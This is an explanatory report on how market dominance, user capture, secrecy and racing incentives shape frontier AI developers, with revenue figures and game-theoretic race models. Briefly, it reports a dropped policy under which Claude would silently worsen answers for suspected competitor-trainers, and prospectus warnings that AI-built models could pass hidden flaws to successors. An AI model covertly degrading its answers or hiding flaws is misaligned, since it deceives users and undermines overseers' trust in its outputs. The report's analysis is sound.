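# How market dominance, user capture and secrecy shape the conduct of private frontier AI developers

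## Who the developers are and what an incentive means here

Frontier developers are the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the leaders in China. Their models write software, help with research and talk with more than a billion people. Several of these companies' leaders have warned that the technology could do great harm through misuse or loss of human control.

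Competing private individuals and firms, rather than governments, make most of the day-to-day decisions about these models, including when a model is ready, who may use it and how much outsiders learn about it. A developer that pulls ahead may reach market dominance, meaning it can set prices or terms without losing most of its customers to rivals. It may also gain from user capture, which means making users likely to stay through habit, stored data, defaults or the difficulty or expense of leaving, and not only through better service. Finally, it may gain from competitive secrecy, which means withholding information because rivals could use it.

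### The developers

The table shows who has the final say in each company, whether the public can buy its shares and where its money comes from, as of November 2026.

| Developer | Who controls it | Shares on a stock exchange? | Main source of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints every director | No; it has put off a planned listing | ChatGPT subscriptions and usage fees |
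| Anthropic (Claude) | Seven co-founders, with a trust that elects most directors | Yes, since November 2026 | Usage fees, mostly from businesses |
| Google (Gemini) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through the parent company Alphabet | Yes | Advertising |
| Meta (owner of Facebook) | Mark Zuckerberg | Yes | Advertising |
| xAI, part of SpaceX (Grok) | Elon Musk | Yes, since June 2026 | Starlink satellite internet |
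| DeepSeek | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | No | Usage fees, with money from investors |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | A partnership of senior managers that nominates most directors | Yes | Online retail and cloud computing |

For OpenAI and Anthropic, AI is the whole business. Anthropic charges most customers by how much they use its models. Its revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. About 100 million people, or 8.5% of weekly users, pay for ChatGPT, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. OpenAI took in roughly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but still made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which its investors have to cover. DeepSeek has also turned to outside investors, and its $12 billion round was close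 to completion in October, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

The other American developers can draw on older businesses. Advertising pays for AI at Google and Meta. SpaceX, the rocket company that bought xAI in 2026, has Starlink, which made an operating profit of $4.42 billion in 2025. That was well short of the $12.7 billion in capital spending on AI that year, according to Reuters' *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*.

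Losing customers would therefore affect these companies differently. A shrinking share of the AI market would threaten Anthropic's existence as a business. Google could lose money on AI for years, but its advertising business would be at risk if people started asking a rival's chatbot their questions instead of using a search engine. Google also profits when its rival Anthropic does well, because it owns a stake in the company. That stake was worth more than $100 billion at the price of Anthropic's share offering, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

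### Private control

A company is under private control when private persons or firms, rather than a state, hold the decision rights in it. This is true whether or not its shares trade on an exchange, so the phrase "going public" is misleading. When a company lists, the public buys a claim on its future profits, with as many or as few votes as the founders chose to attach.

SpaceX is the clearest case. *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (Ruwitch, 2026) described the company's June offering as the first of three very large ones expected from AI companies that year. The public bought shares with one vote each, while Musk and a handful of insiders kept shares with ten. That left Musk with 85% of the votes, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*. Reuters also found clauses in the prospectus that send shareholders' disputes to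 arbitration and could limit their influence over board elections.

Google's and Meta's founders have relied on shares that carry ten votes each since their companies listed. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) grouped Anthropic with these companies because its seven co-founders kept 50.1% of the votes when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

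Owning a large part of a company doesn't guarantee control either. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the business and the OpenAI Foundation held 26%, though these percentages will have changed because investors have since put in a great deal of new money. Yet only the Foundation appoints the directors of the business, and it can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Having a nonprofit parent makes OpenAI unusual among large technology companies, but control of it is still private, because its directors are private persons whom no electorate chose.

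The definition fits China less well. Alibaba's managers run the company, but in November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the listing of its affiliate Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. The state's power to do this gives it some of the decision rights, regardless of who owns the shares.

A listing does require a company to publish its accounts and describe its risks. Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026) lists freedom from constant reporting to shareholders as one advantage of staying private. A listing also puts a daily market price on the controllers' own shares. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, held about 245 million of its shares at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so a $10 move in the share price changes his wealth by about $2.5 billion. The founders therefore have reason to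 care what outside shareholders think of the company, even though those shareholders cannot outvote them.

### Incentive and motive

An incentive is what a company, or a person in it, gains or loses by doing something, while a motive is what the company's leaders want. If the chief executive resigns, their motives leave with them, but most of the incentives remain, because customers, investors and rivals respond to what the company does and care much less about why.

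Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of their safety. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added. Even if he meant every word, he would face losses if his staff found a worrying behaviour in a finished model some months later and asked for eight more weeks of tests. During those weeks some customers would move to a rival's newer model, the share price might fall, and a few engineers might leave for a company that ships sooner. His sincerity would make him more willing to accept these losses, but it would not reduce them.

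Sincerity can even add to the pressure. A leader who believes that his company is more careful than its rivals has a moral reason to stay ahead of them, and every delay then seems to help the less careful companies. Formal models of racing, discussed later, make this argument precise. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi got a similar impression from Anthropic's share prospectus, namely that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over more of the work of improving AI, and that it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. This is one critic's reading of a document that Anthropic wrote for investors, who want to hear about growth, so it is better evidence of the company's incentives than of its leaders' motives.

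Outsiders cannot see motives, and public statements are a poor guide to them. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its models, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, endorsed it. None of the four companies lost customers by supporting the essay. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* contrasted this agreement with the launches around the start of October, among them two new Claude models, a new ChatGPT interface and a Google agent for office work. The contrast is fair but limited, because a company can sell cheap models while it holds back its most capable systems. One of the two Claude models, Haiku 5.5, costs about 75% less to run than Haiku 4.5.

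Acts that require a sacrifice are better evidence, although they can also have more than one explanation. At the end of September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put off the company's stock market listing until it could make "confident safety decisions". The delay kept OpenAI from the largest source of capital while it was losing billions of dollars a quarter. But private investors were willing to put money in, and the market for AI shares soon worsened. OpenAI had to scale back even its private fundraising, which had started with a target of $30 billion or more, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. So a chief executive who cared only about money might also have welcomed the delay.

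### Costs that fall on other people

Incentives would be much less of a worry if each developer bore the full cost of its actions. An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than those who made it. Externalities can make a release profitable for the developer but harmful to others.

A developer can release a model now or wait. Early release is worth 10 units to it but carries a 1% chance of an accident that does 2,000 units of damage, so the expected harm is 1% of 2,000, or 20. The developer's entire worth is 100, so an accident would bankrupt it and the remaining 1,900 would fall on everyone else. Its own expected loss is therefore 1% of 100, or 1.

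- Result for the developer: 10 − 1 = +9
- Result for everyone, the developer included: 10 − 20 = −10

The developer releases, and the world is worse off by 10. Let G be the developer's gain, H the expected harm and s the share of the harm that the developer bears. The developer gains by releasing whenever G is greater than s × H, but the release is worthwhile overall only when G is greater than H. Here s is 5% and H is 20, so a developer that stands to gain between 1 and 20 will release even though this does more harm than good. With a gain of 10, it would hold back only if it bore more than half of the expected harm.

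This sum leaves out the benefits to users. If early release also gave them benefits worth 15 beyond the price they pay, the total would be +5 and the release would be right. A rule that made the developer pay for all the harm, with no credit for those benefits, would then stop a release that ought to go ahead. People disagree about how large the benefits and harms of a real model are, and this example cannot settle that.

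Anthropic's prospectus describes a risk similar to the bankruptcy in the example. The company warned investors that a "catastrophic AI-related incident" could cause damage too large to insure, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Insurance normally makes a company bear part of an externality it causes, because insurers charge more for riskier conduct. If no insurer will sell coverage, the company doesn't face that charge. The warning is not an estimate of how likely such an incident is, since companies list risks partly to protect themselves against later lawsuits. Anthropic's list ran to about 94 pages.

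### Safety commitments and public accountability

A developer can try to bind itself before temptation arises by making a safety commitment, a published promise to test for certain dangers and to add protections, delay or stop under stated conditions. Amodei's pledge on the day of the listing contains no such conditions. Nobody outside Anthropic could point to a test result that would oblige the company to wait, so the pledge is closer to a statement of motive. In September he and Altman also promised to admit independent evaluators with "employee-like access". Outsiders can at least check whether the evaluators were admitted, but the promise doesn't specify what happens if the evaluators find something alarming.

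In the example above, a commitment discourages early release because the developer would lose customers, staff and trust by breaking its word. If these losses total less than 9, the developer still gains by releasing early.

Public accountability is the duty to explain decisions to outsiders who can check the explanation and impose consequences. A listed company is weakly accountable in this way to its shareholders, who receive audited accounts and can sell their shares, though at SpaceX they cannot remove Musk. Shareholders also have little incentive to correct an externality, because they share in the developer's gain of 10 and bear little of the loss of 1,900 that falls on everyone else.

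OpenAI's reorganisation came closer to meeting the full definition. The company completed it only after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who answer to the public and could have challenged the plan in court. The talks covered the company's legal form and governance, and OpenAI still decided for itself whether to release any particular model.

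## What market leadership is worth and how long it lasts

A developer that decides for itself when to release a model will weigh what it could earn by leading the market. The value of leading depends on how much more a leader earns than its rivals and how long it stays ahead.

### Fixed costs and scale

Training a frontier model costs a great deal before the model has any customers. This is a fixed cost, because it stays the same however many people use the model. Serving customers is a variable cost, which rises with use, but answering one more question costs little.

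Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion to train equally good models, and serving a customer costs either of them $20 a year. One has 100 million customers and the other has 10 million.

- Larger developer: $1 billion ÷ 100 million + $20 = $30 per customer
- Smaller developer: $1 billion ÷ 10 million + $20 = $120 per customer

If the larger developer charges $50, it makes $20 on each customer, or $2 billion in all, which it can spend on a better model. The smaller developer would lose $70 on each customer at that price, but its customers would probably leave if it charged more.

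This advantage shrinks if a latecomer can reach the same quality for less. With a training bill of $100 million, the smaller developer would also pay only $10 per customer for training. One way to cut the bill is distillation, training a model on a better model's answers. Some of the leader's revenue may come from companies copying it. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) lists the share of Anthropic's sales that comes from distillation as an unanswered question for investors.

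A price war can also eliminate the leader's profit. If customers see no difference between the two models, each developer gains by undercutting the other until the price approaches $20, the cost of serving one more person. Neither then recovers its $1 billion. Economists call this Bertrand competition. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) thought the AI market was close to it because many observers believed prices barely covered variable costs. A leader therefore benefits from large fixed costs only if its model is clearly better or its customers are slow to leave, which depends on the switching costs discussed later.

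### The case for lasting dominance

Korinek and Vipra also explain how the market could tip, meaning that one seller pulls so far ahead that others cannot catch up. They start with the rising cost of training, citing an estimate that spending on compute for leading models roughly tripled every year. If developers together earned $30 billion after the cost of serving customers, and each had to spend $3 billion to stay at the frontier, the market would have room for ten. If earnings then doubled every year while the cost tripled, it would have room for six after one year, four after two and two after three.

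The conclusion depends on costs growing faster than the market, which has not happened recently at Anthropic. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about twelve times that of a year earlier, while its spending on compute and infrastructure was about 4.3 times the earlier level, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). A growing market can support more developers even as entry becomes more expensive.

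Data from users is a weaker reason to expect dominance. The developer of a popular chatbot can use its many conversations to improve the next model and attract more users, but Korinek and Vipra note that such data is not the main source of better quality. They add that a lagging company may benefit more from extra data than the leader if the returns diminish quickly. Chatbots also lack most of the network effects that protect a social network, since a person gains little when a friend joins ChatGPT.

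Skilled staff are scarce, and they prefer to work where they have plenty of compute and good colleagues. A newcomer therefore has to pay extra to hire them away from the leaders. But staff can leave to start a rival, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. xAI reached third place on a widely used ranking within 17 months of its founding in March 2023, so the shortage of staff did not keep out a newcomer with enough money.

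### AI research done by AI

The argument for dominance is strongest if AI speeds up AI research, because a developer with better internal models could then build the next ones faster. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and its tools let it do in 12 months what takes a rival 15. Its lead grows to nine months after one year and twelve after two, even if the tools never improve. If each new model speeds up research further, the lead grows faster and faster.

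This can happen only if further progress does not become so difficult that it cancels the gain in speed, and if rivals cannot get equally good tools. A leader that sells its best model gives rivals some of the same help, so it has a commercial reason to restrict their use of it. According to Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Anthropic adopted a policy in 2026 that could silently worsen Claude's answers for users who appeared to be training competing systems, then dropped it after criticism.

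Developers already use AI for much of their programming. Google said in 2024 that AI produced more than 25% of its new code, and Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. These figures do not measure the speed of research, because a team can write code almost instantly and still wait weeks for an experiment to finish. If every leading developer has similar tools, none gains a lead from them.

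The largest gain would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design, build and train their successors without people directing each step. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's view in June that AI had not reached this stage but that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". thezvi describes "closing the loop" in this way as Anthropic's core business plan. If his reading of the prospectus is right, the company needs automated research to keep up with its rivals, and giving it up for safety would endanger the whole business.

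Using AI to build new models also creates dangers. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned in its prospectus that AI-built models could pass hidden flaws to their successors, and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and protect them. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that Anthropic has considered requiring human review of decisions in some research and development processes. Such reviews take time, so a developer that skipped them could gain on one that didn't.

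### How long leads have lasted

So far, leads in capability have been short. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, a ranking in which people compare two models' answers to the same request and choose the better one.

The table shows the scores at that time. If the leading model is Δ points ahead of another, its chance of giving the preferred answer is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

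| Model | Score | Chance that people preferred the leader's answer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (OpenAI) | 1340 | Leader |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 1303 | 55% |
| Grok-2 (xAI) | 1290 | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 1286 | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 1267 | 60% |
| GPT-4, original version (OpenAI) | 1186 | 71% |

An even match would be 50%, so a customer who chose the fourth-best model gave up little. First place had also changed hands several times that year. Anthropic held it briefly in March, and Google took it in early August. OpenAI repeatedly released an update soon after losing it. But the ranking may understate the leader's advantage, because most good models can handle everyday requests and their differences show up more on difficult work.

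Llama 3.1 was an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run. Several of the models that had overtaken GPT-4 were open-weight, so free models took less than 20 months to catch up with what had been the world's best model. Once that happens, a developer can charge high prices only for what the free models cannot do. Meta could afford to give Llama away because it earns its money from advertising. If companies with other sources of income stopped releasing free models, free models could take longer to catch up.

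Prices fell quickly too. In under 20 months OpenAI cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92%, or by half about every five and a half months. It charged close to its estimated cost, so customers received most of the saving. A dominant company could have kept more of it. OpenAI was still cutting prices on its cheaper models in autumn 2026 and told investors that more cuts were possible, according to The Paypers (2026).

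Developers were still overtaking one another in 2026. thezvi thought Anthropic fell behind OpenAI in practical quality during the third quarter, when users disliked several of its Opus models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 the same month as Astra. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic says in its prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, so it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive.

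### What leaders earn

The lead in revenue has lasted longer than the lead in capability, but it has also changed hands. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI, counting its own sales and Microsoft's, while Anthropic was too small to be listed separately. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion, compared with roughly $10 billion at OpenAI.

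Reports conflict on OpenAI's more recent revenue. The Paypers, relaying a Reuters source, reported annualised revenue of $50 billion in October and a projection of $70 billion by the end of the year. Axios, citing unnamed sources, had already reported nearly $70 billion on 29 September. Annualised revenue usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, so $50 billion implies about $4.2 billion a month and $70 billion about $5.8 billion. OpenAI averaged about $3.3 billion a month in the third quarter, so the lower figure is more plausible. Even the higher figure would only put OpenAI about level with Anthropic, whose third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

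Anthropic's results also suggest how much revenue a developer can lose by falling behind. Its revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, after growing 132% and 144% in the previous two quarters, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. OpenAI told investors that its growth had sped up after Astra. If Anthropic had grown 132% again, it would have taken in nearly $10 billion more that quarter. Weaker models explain only part of that shortfall, because growth normally slows as a company gets bigger and some observers blamed a seasonal dip. Anthropic still added $5.4 billion in quarterly revenue, so falling behind slowed its growth without driving most of its customers away.

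Those customers could leave fairly easily. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two of them, and many large clients had no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO: $42 billion loss, $2 trillion valuation?* (2026). But Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier.

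High revenue has not yet brought high profits. Anthropic made an operating profit of 8% of revenue in the second quarter, then an operating loss of 3% of revenue in the third. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) describes the same reversal. Anthropic blamed it mainly on $5 billion of computing capacity it had secured at short notice. Such capacity costs more than capacity under the long contracts discussed later. Strong competition would produce thin profits, but so would investing for future dominance.

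### One dominant company or a few

These figures do not fit a market dominated by one company, because no developer has shown that it can set prices or terms without losing most of its customers. By contrast, Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for specialised data-centre processors. No developer has held a comparable share of the market for AI models since rivals caught up with GPT-4.

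The figures better fit a small and fairly stable group of companies, which economists call an oligopoly. Its members often change rank, but few companies join or leave. The top four developers in November 2024 were OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, and the heads of the same four supported slower development in September 2026. Chinese developers, including Alibaba, were already close behind in 2024.

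Smaller American companies have struggled to keep competing. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI as part of a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon and Google made similar deals with the start-ups Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think that the rising cost of competing was an important reason for these deals.

Customers can do well in such a market, since even four sellers may cut prices sharply, but outsiders have little say over what the four build. Konwinski, who wants a publicly supported research commons, objects that a handful of private companies decide who may work at the frontier and what research they may do. He says a new model now costs billions of dollars to train, so university researchers cannot simply build their own.

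Low prices today do not rule out dominance later. Many digital platforms went through years of losses and fierce competition before one or a few companies survived and began to make large profits. Better signs that one company is coming to dominate the market would be that its lead grows with each new model and that it raises its profit margin without losing customers.

### Why belief in the prize is enough

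A developer can have reason to spend heavily on pursuing dominance even if it will probably not achieve it. Suppose lasting dominance would be worth $5 trillion, there is a 10% chance that anyone achieves it, and five developers are equally likely to be the winner. Each has a 2% chance, with an expected value of $100 billion. If falling behind halved a developer's chance, that value would drop by $50 billion, so even a short delay could look expensive.

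Overconfidence makes this worse. If each of the five believed its chance was 4% instead of 2%, each would be willing to spend up to $200 billion. Together they could spend $1 trillion pursuing a prize with an expected value of $500 billion.

*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer et al., 2025) states that leading developers expect the most capable general model to take most of the market. It offers no internal documents to prove this, and many of its authors work for Martian, a company with an interest in software that directs questions to different models. How developers and investors use their money is stronger evidence. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion, mostly for compute. That total is about 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Investors valued the company at about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, or 19 times that revenue, although it had just reported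 an operating loss.

Part of that value depends on continued rapid growth. In early October, prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion. They lowered their estimate to $1.4-1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances later that month, according to The Paypers. Technology shares were also falling, so slower growth does not account for the whole change. Still, the company's leaders could see that disappointing results might cost its owners hundreds of billions of dollars.

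Market leadership may turn out to be worth little. Korinek and Vipra mention one economist's estimate that generative AI would add only 0.07% a year to economic growth over a decade. But developers have to decide how much to spend before anyone knows whether such estimates are right. When many of them believe that only a few companies can win, their spending raises the cost of staying at the frontier and drives out companies that cannot keep up, which helps to make the belief true.

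## Why competing developers move faster than they would together

Each developer gains from arriving before the others, which gives all of them a reason to race, meaning to develop faster than they would jointly choose. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the concern OpenAI expressed years earlier in its Charter about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Nobody can observe the speed that developers would choose together, so researchers have built models that calculate it and compare it with the speed that results when each developer decides alone.

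### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety is also the chance that its AI succeeds, so a winner with a safety of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

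Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on its "enmity" towards that rival. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, which means a team considers a rival's success 40% as bad as a disaster. A leader can have high enmity because he sincerely distrusts his rivals or because he only wants the money, and in the model he takes the same risks either way.

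Suppose the leading team is 0.2 ahead of the next team in capability, everyone knows this, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety of 0.9, the second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.7. The second team would do so, because winning would be worth about 0.7 to it and letting the leader win would be worth only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The leader therefore has to cut its safety until the second team gains nothing by overtaking, which happens at 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, where the second team gets 0.2 either way. At that level of safety, the leader wins with a 60% chance of disaster.

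If the leader had been 0.5 ahead, it could have taken every precaution and still won. A close race is therefore more dangerous than a one-sided one, which is a concern for the AI industry because its leads have usually been short.

Armstrong and colleagues also varied what the teams know. The table applies their formulas to a case where each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In this case, abandoning all precautions gives a team a gain equal to the gap between the least and most capable teams possible.

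| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know no one's capability, even their own | If each knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and one that knows a rival is close behind will cut its precautions to stay in front. Without that knowledge, teams have less reason to do either. This is a weak argument for secrecy among today's developers, though, because they can try each other's models and read public rankings. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

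Lower enmity reduces the danger in every case, and sharing the prize is one way to lower it. Bova and colleagues studied a windfall clause, under which developers promise to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. If the winner had to give away half, and every team valued the donations as highly as its own success, enmity would fall by half. For two teams that began with an enmity of 1 and knew each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster would fall from 67% to 42%. But the teams would have to trust the winner to pay, and a company that rich might be able to evade its promise.

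In this highly simplified model, each team makes a single choice, and precautions always slow it down. The percentages come from assumed values, so they are useful only for showing what raises or lowers the danger.

### More developers and racing at a loss

The table also shows the danger rising with the number of teams. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached a similar result with a different model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental work, and each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

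They also found that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

Suppose three developers are racing, with a 19% chance of a catastrophe in which every developer would lose 1,000 units, and a fourth is deciding whether to join. Joining would raise the chance of catastrophe to 20% and give the fourth developer a one-in-four chance of a prize worth 100 units, which it could enjoy only if there were no catastrophe.

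- If it stays out: −19% × 1,000 = −190
- If it joins: −20% × 1,000 + 25% × 80% × 100 = −180

The fourth developer joins the race. Yet even a developer certain to win would expect to lose 120, since its average gain from the prize would be 80 and its average loss from the danger would be 200. If nobody raced, each would get 0. Most of the expected loss is the same whatever the fourth developer does, so it hardly affects the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same argument about rival states, where the shared catastrophe cancels out when each state decides whether to race.

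This could explain why company leaders warn about AI while spending billions of dollars on it. It could also explain why some ask for regulation, because a limit on all companies would free each one from having to keep up. But a leader who wanted good publicity, or rules that would burden smaller rivals, might say the same things.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that its effect on the danger reverses at the critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make development safer when there are few firms, because each can then put more into safety as well as speed. A limit on compute could therefore make development more dangerous in such a market. Which side of the critical number the frontier developers are on depends on the size of the prize and the danger, as well as on how many developers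 there are.

### The price of a month's delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asked how much danger a month of delay must remove before a developer will accept the delay. His model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer spends 5% of its compute on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers.

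The danger comes both from using a capable model and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research gradually reduces both risks. Slower development leaves more time to learn before each advance, but it also prolongs exposure to models that are already dangerous. In Gan's main case, the extra learning outweighs the longer exposure, so a month of delay makes catastrophe less likely.

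Let V be the hazard that a month of delay by every developer would remove. A racing developer accepts the month only if V is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

- N is the number of developers, here 3.
- r is the monthly discount rate, which is the cost of receiving the same reward a month later, here 0.25%.
- κ (kappa) measures how much an earlier arrival improves a developer's odds of winning the prize, here 0.075 a month. A year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 2.5.
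- π (pi) is the share of the industry's final value that goes only to the winner, here 50%.

The formula follows from what one developer gains and loses by waiting. A month's delay costs it 0.25% of its expected payoff because the reward comes later, and another 2.5% because its odds of winning get worse. The total cost is 2.75%. Its own models account for a third of the industry's hazard, so delaying them removes only a third of V. The developer therefore waits only if V ÷ 3 is at least 2.75%, which means that V must be at least 8.25%. Gan rounds this to 8.3% and divides it into three parts:

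- Discounting: r = 0.25%
- Hazard that the developer doesn't count, because it falls on the other two: (N − 1)r = 0.50%
- The contest for the prize: κ(N − 1)π = 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5%

Under a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competing developer, all three developers slow down together, so the industry gets the whole of V and no developer falls behind the others. The only remaining loss is from discounting, so waiting a month is worthwhile whenever V is at least 0.25%. When V is between 0.25% and 8.25%, the developers would gain by all waiting another month, but none would do so alone.

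These percentages measure cumulative hazard, which differs from the probability of catastrophe. If the chance of avoiding a catastrophe were 25%, removing 8.3% of the hazard would raise that chance to about 27%.

The table shows what happens in Gan's main case.

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
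| Three developers, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

By Gan's formulas, each developer's expected payoff is more than three times as large under the common rule as under racing. The rule maximises the developers' joint payoff, which excludes harm to everyone else, so the public might want an even slower pace. That payoff also excludes customers' gains from better models, which are a reason to go faster.

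The common rule almost stops capability research. Progress continues only because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the developers do, which would multiply it by almost 3,000 in 69 months. Investors might not pay for that much compute if the companies had nearly stopped improving their models.

### What the numbers can and cannot show

Gan took the 18 months that racing developers spend in the takeoff period, and the 75% chance of catastrophe, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also set the racing speed by assuming that racing developers spend 50% of their compute on capability research, then chose the strength of the contest to match that speed. At that speed V is 8.3%, and discounting and uncounted hazard together supply only 0.75%, so he had to attribute the remaining 7.5% to the contest, however strong it is in reality. The results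 illustrate how the incentives could combine but do not measure them.

They are also sensitive to the assumptions. If the contest were half as strong, the racing developers would take 29 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If it were twice as strong, they would take under 15 months and the chance would be 81%.

Gan also refitted the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. Racing developers would then accept a month's delay only if it removed 1.7% of hazard, about seven times the 0.25% required under a common rule. The common rule would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 3.8%. Racing still does harm in this version, but much less than in the 75% version.

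The contest's share of the danger is harder to determine, because the contest and developers' undercounting of the hazard from their own research reinforce each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard needs V to be three times as large before it will risk losing the prize. In the 75% case, making the prize independent of speed would close 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If each developer already counted all the hazard its research adds, the same change would account for only 39% of the gap. When the results of removing the contest first and removing it second are averaged, the contest explains 65% of the gap in the 75% case and 44% in the 25% case.

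If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, competition is not necessary to explain the racing speed in the model, because discounting and uncounted hazard alone would push developers past that speed. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%, but those researchers were not asked to assume a full-speed takeoff, so their answers may understate the full-speed risk.

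A more basic disagreement is whether waiting helps at all. If researchers learned nothing about safety during a delay, slower development would only prolong the exposure to dangerous models. Developers would then not slow down, whether they raced or followed a common rule. People who oppose a slowdown may therefore accept Gan's reasoning about competition but reject his result, because they expect safety to improve mainly through building and using stronger models.

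The table assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed stays the same however many developers there are. When Gan instead let each new developer add its own hazard, developers could slow down as their number grew, but the total risk still rose from one to five developers in every case he calculated.

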